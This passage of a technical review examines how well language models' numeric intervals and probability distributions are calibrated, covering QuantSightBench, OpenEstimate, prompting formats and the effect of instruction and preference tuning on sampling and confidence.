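| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 |

Chance cannot explain the shortfall. If a model covers a share c of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is √(c(1 − c)/n). For 79.1% on 1,000 questions this is 1.3 percentage points, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro is more than eight standard errors below 90%. News questions often share a cause, so 1,000 of them are less informative than 1,000 independent ones. But even if they were as informative as only 100 independent ones, the gap would still be 2.7 standard errors. The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 differ by 2.7 points, about one and a half standard errors for two independent samples.

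Mistakes in the answer key would also lower coverage, and an automated pipeline that extracts answers from news articles will make some. But for mistakes alone to lower a calibrated model's coverage to 79.1%, about 12% of the answers would have to be wrong, and the model's intervals would have to miss all of those wrong answers. To explain DeepSeek v3.2's coverage in the same way, 32% of the answers would have to be wrong.

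Many of the misses were large. GPT-5.4 missed 24.7% of the questions, and its average interval score on the logarithmic scale was 7.32. Each miss adds 20 times the logarithm of the ratio between the truth and the nearer bound. If its upper bounds were typically twice its lower bounds, width contributes only 0.69 to the score, and the missed answers must have been beyond the nearer bound by a factor of about 3.8 on average. If the upper bounds were ten times the lower ones, the factor would still be about 2.8. Errors this large suggest that the bell curve behind the table understates large errors, and that some intervals were in the wrong place.

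Some of these may be mistakes about units. An interval in millions for an answer in billions misses by a factor of about 1,000 and adds 138 points to the score, so twenty such mistakes in 1,000 questions would account for 2.8 of GPT-5.4's 7.32. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units bug. Qin and Andriushchenko told the models to match the units in the question but do not report how often the models failed to. They also do not explain how they scored answers or bounds of zero. Their formula adds no constant before taking logarithms, so an interval with a lower bound of zero would get an infinite score.

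### The size of the quantity

Coverage fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, where several covered fewer than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

Small answers may also be easier to cover because they are often counts, and an interval from 2 to 5 contains four of the few plausible values. Large answers may be harder because they offer more chances to confuse thousands, millions and billions. Gemini 3 Pro's average score on questions with answers above 100,000 was 23.7, and a thousandfold error on one question in six would be enough to produce that average.

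Grouping the questions by their true answers also biases the comparison. An unexpectedly large quantity can land in a higher group than expected, and intervals are more likely to miss such quantities. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore tend to have lower coverage in the highest group. Grouping by each model's median forecast would avoid this bias, since the model produces it before anyone knows the outcome.

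### Reasoning effort and search

Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort of four models, with background information but no search. The table shows their coverage.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

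Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance, at about three and a half standard errors. Its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the higher coverage did not come simply from wider intervals. The changes for the other three models are all below one and a half standard errors. This fits fairly well with Hobor and colleagues' finding that effort had no significant effect on coverage for population statistics.

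The effect of search is less clear. According to Qin and Andriushchenko, it improved results most for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, and less for the leading commercial ones. For two of the commercial models, coverage seems to have fallen. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 76% to 78% of the answers with background information and 74.6% with search, while Sonnet 4.5's covered 70% to 73% with background information and 68.0% with search. These differences are small, and Qin and Andriushchenko do not state the reasoning effort for the search runs. The fall could still be real, because reading an article about a quantity can lead a model to narrow its interval, and if the interval shrinks by more than the estimate improves, coverage goes down.

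Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. The models chose when to stop and searched more on harder questions, so the drop doesn't show that searching reduced coverage. Measuring the effect of another search would require randomly assigning the number of searches. For yes-or-no questions, the evidence reviewed by Metaculus favours repeated searching over a single retrieval.

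### Naming a level in the prompt

When the prompt did not name a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. GPT-5.4's interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44 and Opus 4.6's from 7.00 to 10.71. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that naming a level improves the intervals.

The models did respond to the stated level, but the comparison doesn't show that their unlabelled intervals were less honest. A range given without a level isn't necessarily meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. If GPT-5.4's range represented one standard deviation either side of the estimate, then 68% is exactly the coverage it should have had. The score also treats these ranges as 90% intervals. It adds 20 points per unit of miss, but the correct penalty for a 68% interval is 6.25.

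Models often give such ranges without being asked. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. Judging by these two models, a range like that would contain the true value about two times in three.

Three models also gave intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. They widened their intervals as the level rose, unlike GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval, whose coverage hardly changed, but not enough, and the gap between coverage and the requested level grew.

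The interval scores at these levels are not directly comparable, because even a perfect forecaster's score gets worse as the level rises. If the bounds are the true quantiles, a fraction α/2 of outcomes falls above the upper bound and the same fraction falls below the lower bound, which cancels the penalty factor of 2/α. The expected score is then the average of the outcomes above the upper bound minus the average of those below the lower bound, and these averages move further apart as the level rises. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible expected score is 3.5 at the 80% level, 4.1 at 90% and 4.7 at 95%.

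Gemini 3 Pro's score got worse at higher confidence levels, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that it widened its intervals inefficiently, although a perfect forecaster's score would have followed the same trend. More surprisingly, the scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 improved. The penalty for each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval is 40 at the 95% level and only 10 at the 80% level, so the same intervals score at least as well under the 80% rule as under the 95% rule. If each score used the penalty for its own level, as the published formula implies, these two models would therefore have scored better at the 80% level by giving their 95% intervals.

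### Why wider intervals can still be too narrow

All the models tended to give wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off. Coverage can still be low, because it depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the errors.

Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on easy questions and 20 on hard ones. Intervals that cover 90% of the answers in each group would extend about 3.3 and 33 either side of the estimate. A model that gives 2.3 and 23 correctly makes its intervals ten times wider on the hard questions, but covers only 75% of the answers in both groups. A model that gives 3.3 and 16 covers 90% of the easy answers and 58% of the hard ones, which averages 74% if the groups are equally large. The two models have nearly the same overall coverage but need different corrections. Multiplying every width by the same factor fixes the first model. For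 the second, any factor large enough to correct the hard intervals makes the easy ones too wide.

The trend in QuantSightBench is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width of each interval and the error of its midpoint by the true value. This can make width and error rise together even when the model gives the same answer. For example, an interval from 20 to 180 has a relative width of 3.2 and a relative error of 1 if the truth is 50, but 1.1 and 0.33 if the truth is 150. A fairer test would compare widths with errors on the logarithmic scale, using the stated median as the estimate.

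### Questions that were already settled

Two of the three sample questions Qin and Andriushchenko print do not look like forecasts. One is how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide to developing countries by 2035. Governments agreed on the answer, $300 billion a year, in November 2024. The other is the number of confirmed deaths in the Air India crash by October 2025. The crash happened in June, so a model would have had the death toll, or something close to it, from that summer's news reports.

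Three examples are too few to show how many of the 1,000 questions were already settled. If many were, coverage on the real forecasts is lower than the published figures, because a model that knows the answer can cover it with a narrow interval. For example, if a fifth of the questions were already settled and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 97% of them, its coverage on the rest would be about 75%, compared with the published 79%.

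*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers leaked through the material a model receives from answers leaked through its training data. The second kind of leak limits how long QuantSightBench will be useful. The newest models it tested date from early 2026, before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 families, and a model whose training data extends past September 2025 may have been trained on the outcomes. Telling the model to ignore them does not solve the problem. Metaculus cites an experiment in which models told to disregard the outcomes had Brier scores (the squared error of a probability) that differed by 52% from those of models whose training data did not include them.

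Testing the newest models therefore requires new questions, and there seem to be no published coverage figures for GPT-6 or Claude 5 models on real future quantities. Newer generations tended to do better within each commercial family that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, which is a reason to expect higher coverage from current models. But the gains between generations were too small to assume that the gap has closed.

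### Other tests of numeric forecasts

Most forecasting benchmarks contain questions about whether something will happen, and the few with questions about quantities are hard to compare with QuantSightBench. *Introducing FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) includes yes-or-no, timing and quantity questions, and assesses both the prediction and the model's confidence in it. For a quantity, confidence in a single number is less informative than an interval, because being 70% confident in a deficit of 117.6 million ounces means little until someone defines how close counts as correct.

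*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) does ask for intervals. A model sees only market data and news from before a set time, then gives an 80% interval for a share's return by the end of the trading day, which is graded with the interval score. The only results reported so far come from a pilot with 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on a single day in January 2025. The pilot's coverage figures are between 0.81 and 0.83 for models that made three forecasts each. These figures cannot be the share of intervals that contained the actual return, because with three forecasts that share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The paper presents the pilot as a check of its software, and the pilot provides no evidence about calibration.

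Live tournaments avoid leaked outcomes, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026, with questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On 21 numeric questions, a team of the best bots outscored a team of ten professional forecasters by an average of 3.47 points, whereas bots had lost on numeric questions by 23.2 points in the second quarter of 2025. The bots still trailed slightly on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into samples this small.

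This result looks much better for AI forecasters than the QuantSightBench results, but the score compares the bots with people and does not measure how often the truth fell inside a 90% interval. The bots also enter as a team, whose forecast is the average of its members' distributions. When the members disagree, the average is wider than a typical member's distribution, which counteracts overconfidence. The leading bots also run several rounds of research and combine many model calls, while QuantSightBench tests a single model with one search tool.

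### Simulated worlds and growing quantities

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about simulated worlds to avoid both leaked outcomes and the wait for real ones. In one test, five computer-controlled civilizations compete in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game. The researchers stopped eight games at turn 60, gave 24 models a written report on each, and asked for percentiles of quantities such as a civilization's population or number of cities at a later turn. They then replayed each game 1,000 times from that point with different random events. Coverage here is the share of replays in which the quantity falls inside the model's interval, so a single lucky or unlucky outcome hardly affects it.

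The models' intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the replayed values, but they contained between 22% and 77%. Lee and colleagues point out that an interval in the wrong place can cause this shortfall as easily as one that is too narrow. Most of the quantities grew strongly after turn 60, and the models underestimated the growth. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile 56% of the time, rather than the expected 25%.

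A simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value had an average excess error of 0.070, far lower than the best model's 0.402. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had not seen those other games and ran at their lowest reasoning setting where the developer offered a choice. Still, QuantSightBench has no baseline, so there is no way to tell whether an average score of 7 is good or bad for its questions.

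An earlier study from the same group, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. It gave models the rising phase of simulated epidemics as plain numbers, without mentioning that an intervention would later reduce cases. Models that rank higher on general benchmarks gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series grew linearly before falling, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it, which pushed their 90th percentiles far above the outcome.

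Telling the models what the numbers represented helped them forecast COVID-19 cases but not hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high. Widening such an interval by a factor of 1.5 would not correct an error that large.

The two studies seem to disagree about the same data, weekly measles counts in American states from 1928 to 1962. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor long-range scores of capable models to upper percentiles that were too high. Lee and colleagues report that at 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time, so most upper percentiles were too low. Both can be true if most forecasts were moderately low and a few were enormously high, because the largest misses dominate a score based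 on distance but count the same as any other in a tally of misses. Merrill and colleagues left five models out of one chart because the models' average error exceeded 100,000 cases, which supports this explanation.

The two studies conflict more sharply on the game questions. The earlier study found that more capable models did worse at the longest horizon (−0.42), while the later one found that they did better at every horizon (+0.59 overall). The later study used different questions and compared each forecast with 1,000 replays of the game, whereas the earlier version of the benchmark used a single continuation. The later result is probably more reliable for the game, but it does not overturn the findings on epidemics and prices. For quantities that can grow exponentially, the upper bound is less trustworthy than the lower one, and using a more capable model does not reliably fix this.

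## Asking for a distribution instead of two bounds: OpenEstimate and other prompting studies

Most of the intervals described so far came from asking a model for a lower and an upper bound at a stated confidence level. Psychologists have long known that people answer this request badly and that other formats can get better answers. If the same is true of language models, a better prompt might remove much of the overconfidence without any training or calibration data.

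### How the format changes people's intervals

According to *Confidence interval construction and judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman showed in 2004 that people are more overconfident when they give a single 80% interval than when they estimate its two ends separately, each at 90% confidence. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all possible values into ranges and had people assign each range a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. A program then built a 90% interval from the most probable ranges.

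| Quantity | People | Coverage of stated 90% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals built from ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The Pittsburgh group also gave separate upper and lower bounds. The resulting intervals were about 10°F wider than the ordinary ones but had the same coverage, so Soll and Klayman's format did not help there.

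The temperature results are weak evidence about calibration because everyone was forecasting nearly the same number. The actual highs in Pittsburgh were all between 67°F and 73°F, and an unusually cold week could have made almost everyone miss. The quiz about presidents is a better test because it had 16 different answers. The intervals built from ranges were twice as wide (36 years against 18), but their midpoints were no more accurate and their coverage was still 13 points too low. People who did the range exercise first also gave wider ordinary intervals afterwards.

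### Stating a belief as a prior

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for a whole distribution. The benchmark contains 178 statistics from three datasets: job listings from Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook and a US health survey (NHANES). Most describe a subgroup, such as the average funding of non-tech companies outside the US with more than 10 employees. A program picked each subgroup by combining up to three random conditions, and kept it only if the conditions shifted the average noticeably. Anyone with the dataset can compute the answers, but they are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. Unlike forecasting questions, these questions don't go out of date.

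The model gives a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for the unknown value before any data come in. It can give the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, or the parameters of a beta distribution (for proportions) or a log-normal one (for positive quantities with a long upper tail). The instructions require the spread to describe uncertainty about the average, not differences between individuals. For example, adults' weights may have a standard deviation of 20 kg even when someone knows the average to within 2 kg.

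Renda and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between the prior's mean and the true value. They measured calibration by checking whether the true value fell in each quarter of the prior 25% of the time, and also computed the CRPS. To make the errors interpretable, they compared them with the errors of a simple statistical estimate from five random members of the subgroup.

### What "worth five samples" means

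Renda and colleagues summarise their results by saying that a model's prior is worth about five samples. Suppose that weights within a group of patients have a standard deviation of σ = 20 kg. The average of five random patients then has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 kg. A prior with a standard deviation of σ₀ claims as much knowledge as n₀ = σ²/σ₀² patients, so one with σ₀ = 9 kg claims about five. If the prior has mean μ₀ and n real patients average x̄, the combined estimate is

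(n₀μ₀ + n x̄) / (n₀ + n).

With a prior mean of 90 kg and five patients who average 100 kg, the combined estimate is 95 kg, with a 90% interval from about 85 to 105. If the model gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 3 kg, the prior counts as 44 patients and the real data have little influence. The combined estimate is then 91 kg, with a 90% interval from about 86 to 96.

The "five samples" figure measures the accuracy of the priors, not the models' stated certainty, and it varies by subject. The table shows how often the prior from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than an estimate from random cases.

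| Random cases | Jobs | Companies | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

By this measure, the prior is worth fewer than five cases for jobs and between ten and twenty for health. There is no clear figure for companies, perhaps because a few firms raise most of the money and even thirty random firms give a poor estimate. The priors still helped when combined with data. With five cases, starting from o4-mini's prior gave a better estimate than starting from an uninformative prior about 70% of the time in all three subjects. For health, the advantage had disappeared at thirty cases.

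The full distributions did worse than their means. On the job statistics, o4-mini's CRPS was 2.42 times that of the five-case baseline. For roughly normal data, the baseline's CRPS falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so by this measure the model's prior about pay was worth 5/2.42², or about 0.9, job listings. The ratio was 1.01 for companies and 1.17 for health, though the health ratio is harder to interpret because it averages scores for quantities in different units. GPT-4o, which does no extended reasoning, had higher ratios in all three subjects.

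Overconfidence explains part of this. A bell curve has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, covering 80% of the true values took up to two standard deviations for jobs and health, and three for companies. Their priors were therefore up to 1.6 times too narrow for jobs and health and about 2.3 times too narrow for companies. The stated intervals in QuantSightBench were too narrow by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.9. The questions differ, but there is no sign that asking for a distribution fixed the overconfidence. All the model families also tended to overestimate, which wider priors would not correct.

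### Parameters, percentiles or a mean and a spread

Renda and colleagues compared three formats on o4-mini and GPT-4o. In the direct format, the model gave the parameters of a distribution. In the quantile format, it gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the prompt included a reminder that the 5th percentile means "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". In the third format, it gave a best guess and a standard deviation.

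No format made the estimates much more accurate, but the choice of format affected calibration. The direct format worked best for o4-mini and the quantile format for GPT-4o. In both cases, the model stated more uncertainty with the better format. Renda and colleagues plot these effects but don't give the numbers. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort or the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question) made little difference.

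This comparison included only one model of each type, so it can't show how reasoning models behave in general. The prompts also differed in more than format. The direct prompt for bell curves included instructions to propose at least three candidate priors, work out the 68% and 95% intervals of each and compare them. Those steps might widen a prior regardless of the answer's format.

The quantile format is the closest of the three to Soll and Klayman's separate bounds, and it helped GPT-4o but not o4-mini. Percentiles also do not guarantee good coverage, since the models did poorly with them in Lee and colleagues' simulated games.

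Renda and colleagues did not test Haran and colleagues' format, in which the forecaster assigns probabilities to ranges. The nearest result for a language model comes from Epstein and colleagues, who built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Those intervals had better coverage than the model's stated intervals but a worse interval score at the 90% level. This result doesn't show how a model would do if it had to write out a probability for every range.

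### Whether the width follows the requested level

Psychologists call excessive certainty about a number "overprecision". Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested for it with 6,926 questions on company finance, medicine and general knowledge. They argued that models are better at following instructions than at introspection, so they set the confidence level in the prompt instead of asking the models how confident they were. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage.

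| Requested level | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

Coverage barely changed with the requested confidence level. The model's coverage on medicine was usually 60%, so its apparently perfect calibration at the 60% level was a coincidence. On general knowledge, its 60% intervals were too wide and its 95% intervals were too narrow. The older GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern.

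In the perception-tunnel hypothesis's formula, coverage is proportional to the requested level. Lowering that level from 95% to 60% should therefore have cut coverage from 60% to 38% on medicine and from 67% to 42% on general knowledge, but coverage didn't fall on either. On finance, it fell from 21% to 17%, while the formula gives 13%. The results at these lower levels favour the simpler explanation that GPT-4o-mini gives much the same interval whatever level is requested.

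Bahaj and colleagues also stress that the correlation between interval width and requested level was almost exactly zero. This is much weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because they pooled questions whose answers differ greatly in size, with general-knowledge answers running up to 9.8 trillion. If a model's widths were proportional to the answers and it doubled every width between the 60% and 95% levels, the correlation would still be only about 0.01. They report that two measures of relative width support the same conclusion, and the flat coverage is convincing without the correlation.

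The very low coverage on finance may have a separate cause. The questions come from a dataset about company reports, but Bahaj and colleagues don't list a report among the prompt's components. If GPT-4o-mini had to guess, its estimates would be poor, but an honest 90% interval would then have been extremely wide.

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its average coverage from 68% to 80% on general knowledge and from 60% to 67% on medicine. Coverage rose similarly at every requested confidence level, which suggests that reasoning improved the model's answers rather than its handling of confidence levels. GPT-3.5-turbo gained almost nothing. QuantSightBench showed that some newer models do adjust their intervals to the requested level, but not enough.

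### Merging and revising intervals

Bahaj and colleagues then tried to improve the intervals GPT-4o-mini had already given. They averaged the bounds of several answers, or took the union of the intervals, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. They also showed the model its earlier intervals and had it choose the best one and propose a new one.

| Method | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
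|---|---|---|---|
| Single interval | 18% | 60% | 68% |
| Average of three | 19% | 57% | 65% |
| Union of three | 34% | 71% | 76% |
| Union of nine, from mixed levels | 55% | 82% | 85% |
| Model's choice among three | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| Model's new proposal | 15% | 51% | 59% |

Only the union clearly helped. A union is never narrower than the intervals in it, so higher coverage is expected, and coverage alone can't show whether the extra width was useful. The union also has no nominal level, because it keeps growing as the user asks again. But coverage on finance tripled, which could happen only if repeated intervals often landed in different places, so the variation between answers revealed uncertainty that each single interval left out. Fortuna and Bertalanič found much less variation in single-number answers to Fermi questions, so the benefit of repeated asking probably depends a good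 deal on the model and the questions.

The failure of revision is more surprising. People usually improve when they see other people's answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models have more confidence in their own answers than in identical ones from a user, and that presenting a model's answer as the user's reduces overconfidence. Bahaj and colleagues similarly disguised the source of the intervals, telling GPT-4o-mini that they came from a group of people, but its new intervals still had lower coverage than the old ones. Lowering confidence in someone else's interval may be easier than producing a better one.

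### Fixing the width and asking for the probability

People are less overconfident when they judge a given interval than when they produce one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on judging intervals of given widths. Each prompt gave a person's sex and minimum age. The model predicted the age at death and stated the probability that its prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers computed the correct probability from official US life tables, so they did not have to wait for outcomes or average over them.

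The stated probabilities averaged 53.5% for the five reasoning models, where the correct average was 54.2%, and 66.5% for the six chat models, where it was 52.8%. A good average can hide errors that cancel out. Across all models, the stated probability for the one-year margin was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. The slope would be about 1 for a model that gave the same probability for every margin, and 0 for one that adjusted fully. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated probability barely changed with the margin, much as GPT-4o-mini's answers barely changed with the requested level. The average slope was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

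A user could turn such answers into a 90% interval by widening the margin until the model's stated probability reaches 90%. Haran and colleagues describe an earlier procedure that did this with people and reduced their overprecision. It is unclear whether it would work as well for models on other questions. Life expectancy tables are published, so a model needs to recall a known distribution more than it needs to judge the limits of its own knowledge. Michael and colleagues also did not ask the same models for intervals, so the good result may be due to an easy subject rather than a better format.

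Prompting alone has therefore brought limited gains. Step-by-step reasoning added up to 12 points of coverage for one model, and naming a level added about seven for two others, but no prompt made coverage match the requested level across a broad set of questions. In OpenEstimate, format changes improved calibration by making models less certain, but a prompt writer cannot know how much less certain the models should be without checking their answers against the true ones. Someone who has the true answers can also use them for conformal correction, which, unlike prompting, comes with a coverage guarantee.

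## The same models before and after instruction and preference tuning

Prompts alone haven't fixed the overconfidence, so its cause may lie in the models' training. Instruction tuning or preference tuning could make a base model's intervals too narrow. One way to test this is to ask a model the same questions before and after tuning.

Researchers have run many such tests, but most measure either token-level confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the text of its own answer, or sample spread. Neither measures how wide an interval the model would write if asked for one. Suppose a base model asked for the exponent in the Pennsylvania question answers 12, 13, 14 or 15 about equally often, and states [12, 15] as its 90% interval. After tuning, it might answer 14 every time with a token probability near 100%, yet still state [12, 15]. Tuning would then have eliminated the sample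 spread without making the stated interval any worse.

Most chat models go through both instruction tuning and preference tuning before release, so comparing one with its base model can't show which kind of tuning caused a change.

### Random numbers

A model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 30 should give each number a probability of about 3.3%. Earlier studies checked this by asking many times and counting the answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities directly from open-weight models. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probability of each usual spelling by the probability that the model then stops, and added up the results. Including the probability of stopping prevents an answer of 17 from also counting towards 1.

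Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is 30 if all the numbers are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The table shows the effective number of choices for six of the model pairs, calculated from Ansari's entropy figures.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 |
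| OLMo-2-7B | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.5 | 1.0 |

Entropy fell in all 15 pairs that gave usable answers, with the median dropping from about 26 effective choices in the base models to 6 in the tuned ones. The tuned models did not all favour the same answer. Gemma-3-4B gave 17 with a probability above 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B's favourite moved from 17 to 15. The usual cutoff of unlikely tokens during sampling doesn't explain the drop in entropy, since it typically moved only 3.5% of the probability.

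The base models received two worked examples and no chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's), while the tuned models answered inside their template. The result therefore combines the effects of the new weights and the template. Favouring one random number is also not a false belief, because there is no correct answer. The finding matters for intervals that a user computes from samples. For 100 random numbers from the tuned Gemma model, the middle 90% would almost certainly run from 17 to 17.

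### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models an explicit target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers, but it could not produce the requested mixture.

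The answers were scored by total variation distance, the share of probability that sits on the wrong options, where zero is a perfect match. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.19 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.34 for the tuned version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The OLMo-2 models are more informative because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after every stage of training.

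| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Instruction tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total increase, and reinforcement learning accounts for the remaining 15%. These figures come from one model family and five targets, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere. Preference tuning is clearly not the only cause, because the distance also more than doubled for Mistral's tuned model, and Mistral's public description of that model mentions only instruction tuning.

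Two further experiments suggest that the kind of training matters, not just the amount. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on a very large amount of text and code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. Jang and colleagues also added different shares of the weight change from instruction tuning to the OLMo-2 base model. The distance grew with the share, reaching 0.317 at 100% and 0.410 at 125%.

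When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the target distribution in a single reply, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for sampling. However, the prompt contained the target, so the model only had to repeat it. Their experiment with 100 opinion-poll questions is a better test because the prompt did not contain the answer. GPT-4o's distance from the real poll results was 0.46 when it played 100 survey respondents one at a time and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly.

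A model whose samples have collapsed may still be able to write a reasonable interval, because a stated interval is a kind of description. But Jang and colleagues did not compare the descriptions of base and tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning damages that ability too.

Released models often fail to sample correctly. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 tasks, such as drawing from a Poisson distribution or giving a possible output of a program that uses random numbers. It collected 100 answers per task and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The threshold was lenient, since with 100 answers a model failed a task only if the gap exceeded about 22 percentage points. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while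 Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed about 18%. These scores alone don't show that tuning causes the failures, but they show that greater capability does not restore the spread of answers.

### Token-level confidence

For questions with a right answer, researchers usually measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports this error for six pairs of models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

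| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Calibration error rose in every pair after tuning and rose further with the template, although the tuned models answered more questions correctly. About five sixths of the average increase remained without the template, so most of it came from the change in the weights.

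The template had a larger effect on open questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five pairs of models 22,267 trivia questions and counted near-certain mistakes, meaning wrong answers with an average probability of at least 95% per token. Tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these mistakes as base models. Part of the increase is because tuned models are near-certain more often, including when they are right, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. Calculated from their counts, that share was 2.6% to 3.9% for the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the tuned ones.

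Huang and colleagues then removed the chat template from three tuned models. Mistral-7B made 63 near-certain mistakes as a base model. After tuning, it made 1,630 with the template and 864 without it, so removing the template eliminated about half of the increase. It eliminated about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These counts suggest that the weights don't account for most of the increase, contrary to what Huang and colleagues concluded. Even without the template, though, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain mistakes as their base versions.

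In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues asked for ten more answers to the factual questions that tuned models had got wrong with near-certainty, and 68% of those mistakes came back unchanged. They also used disagreement among a model's samples to identify wrong answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so chance is 0.5. Asking a tuned model the same question repeatedly may therefore tell a user very little about whether its answer is right.

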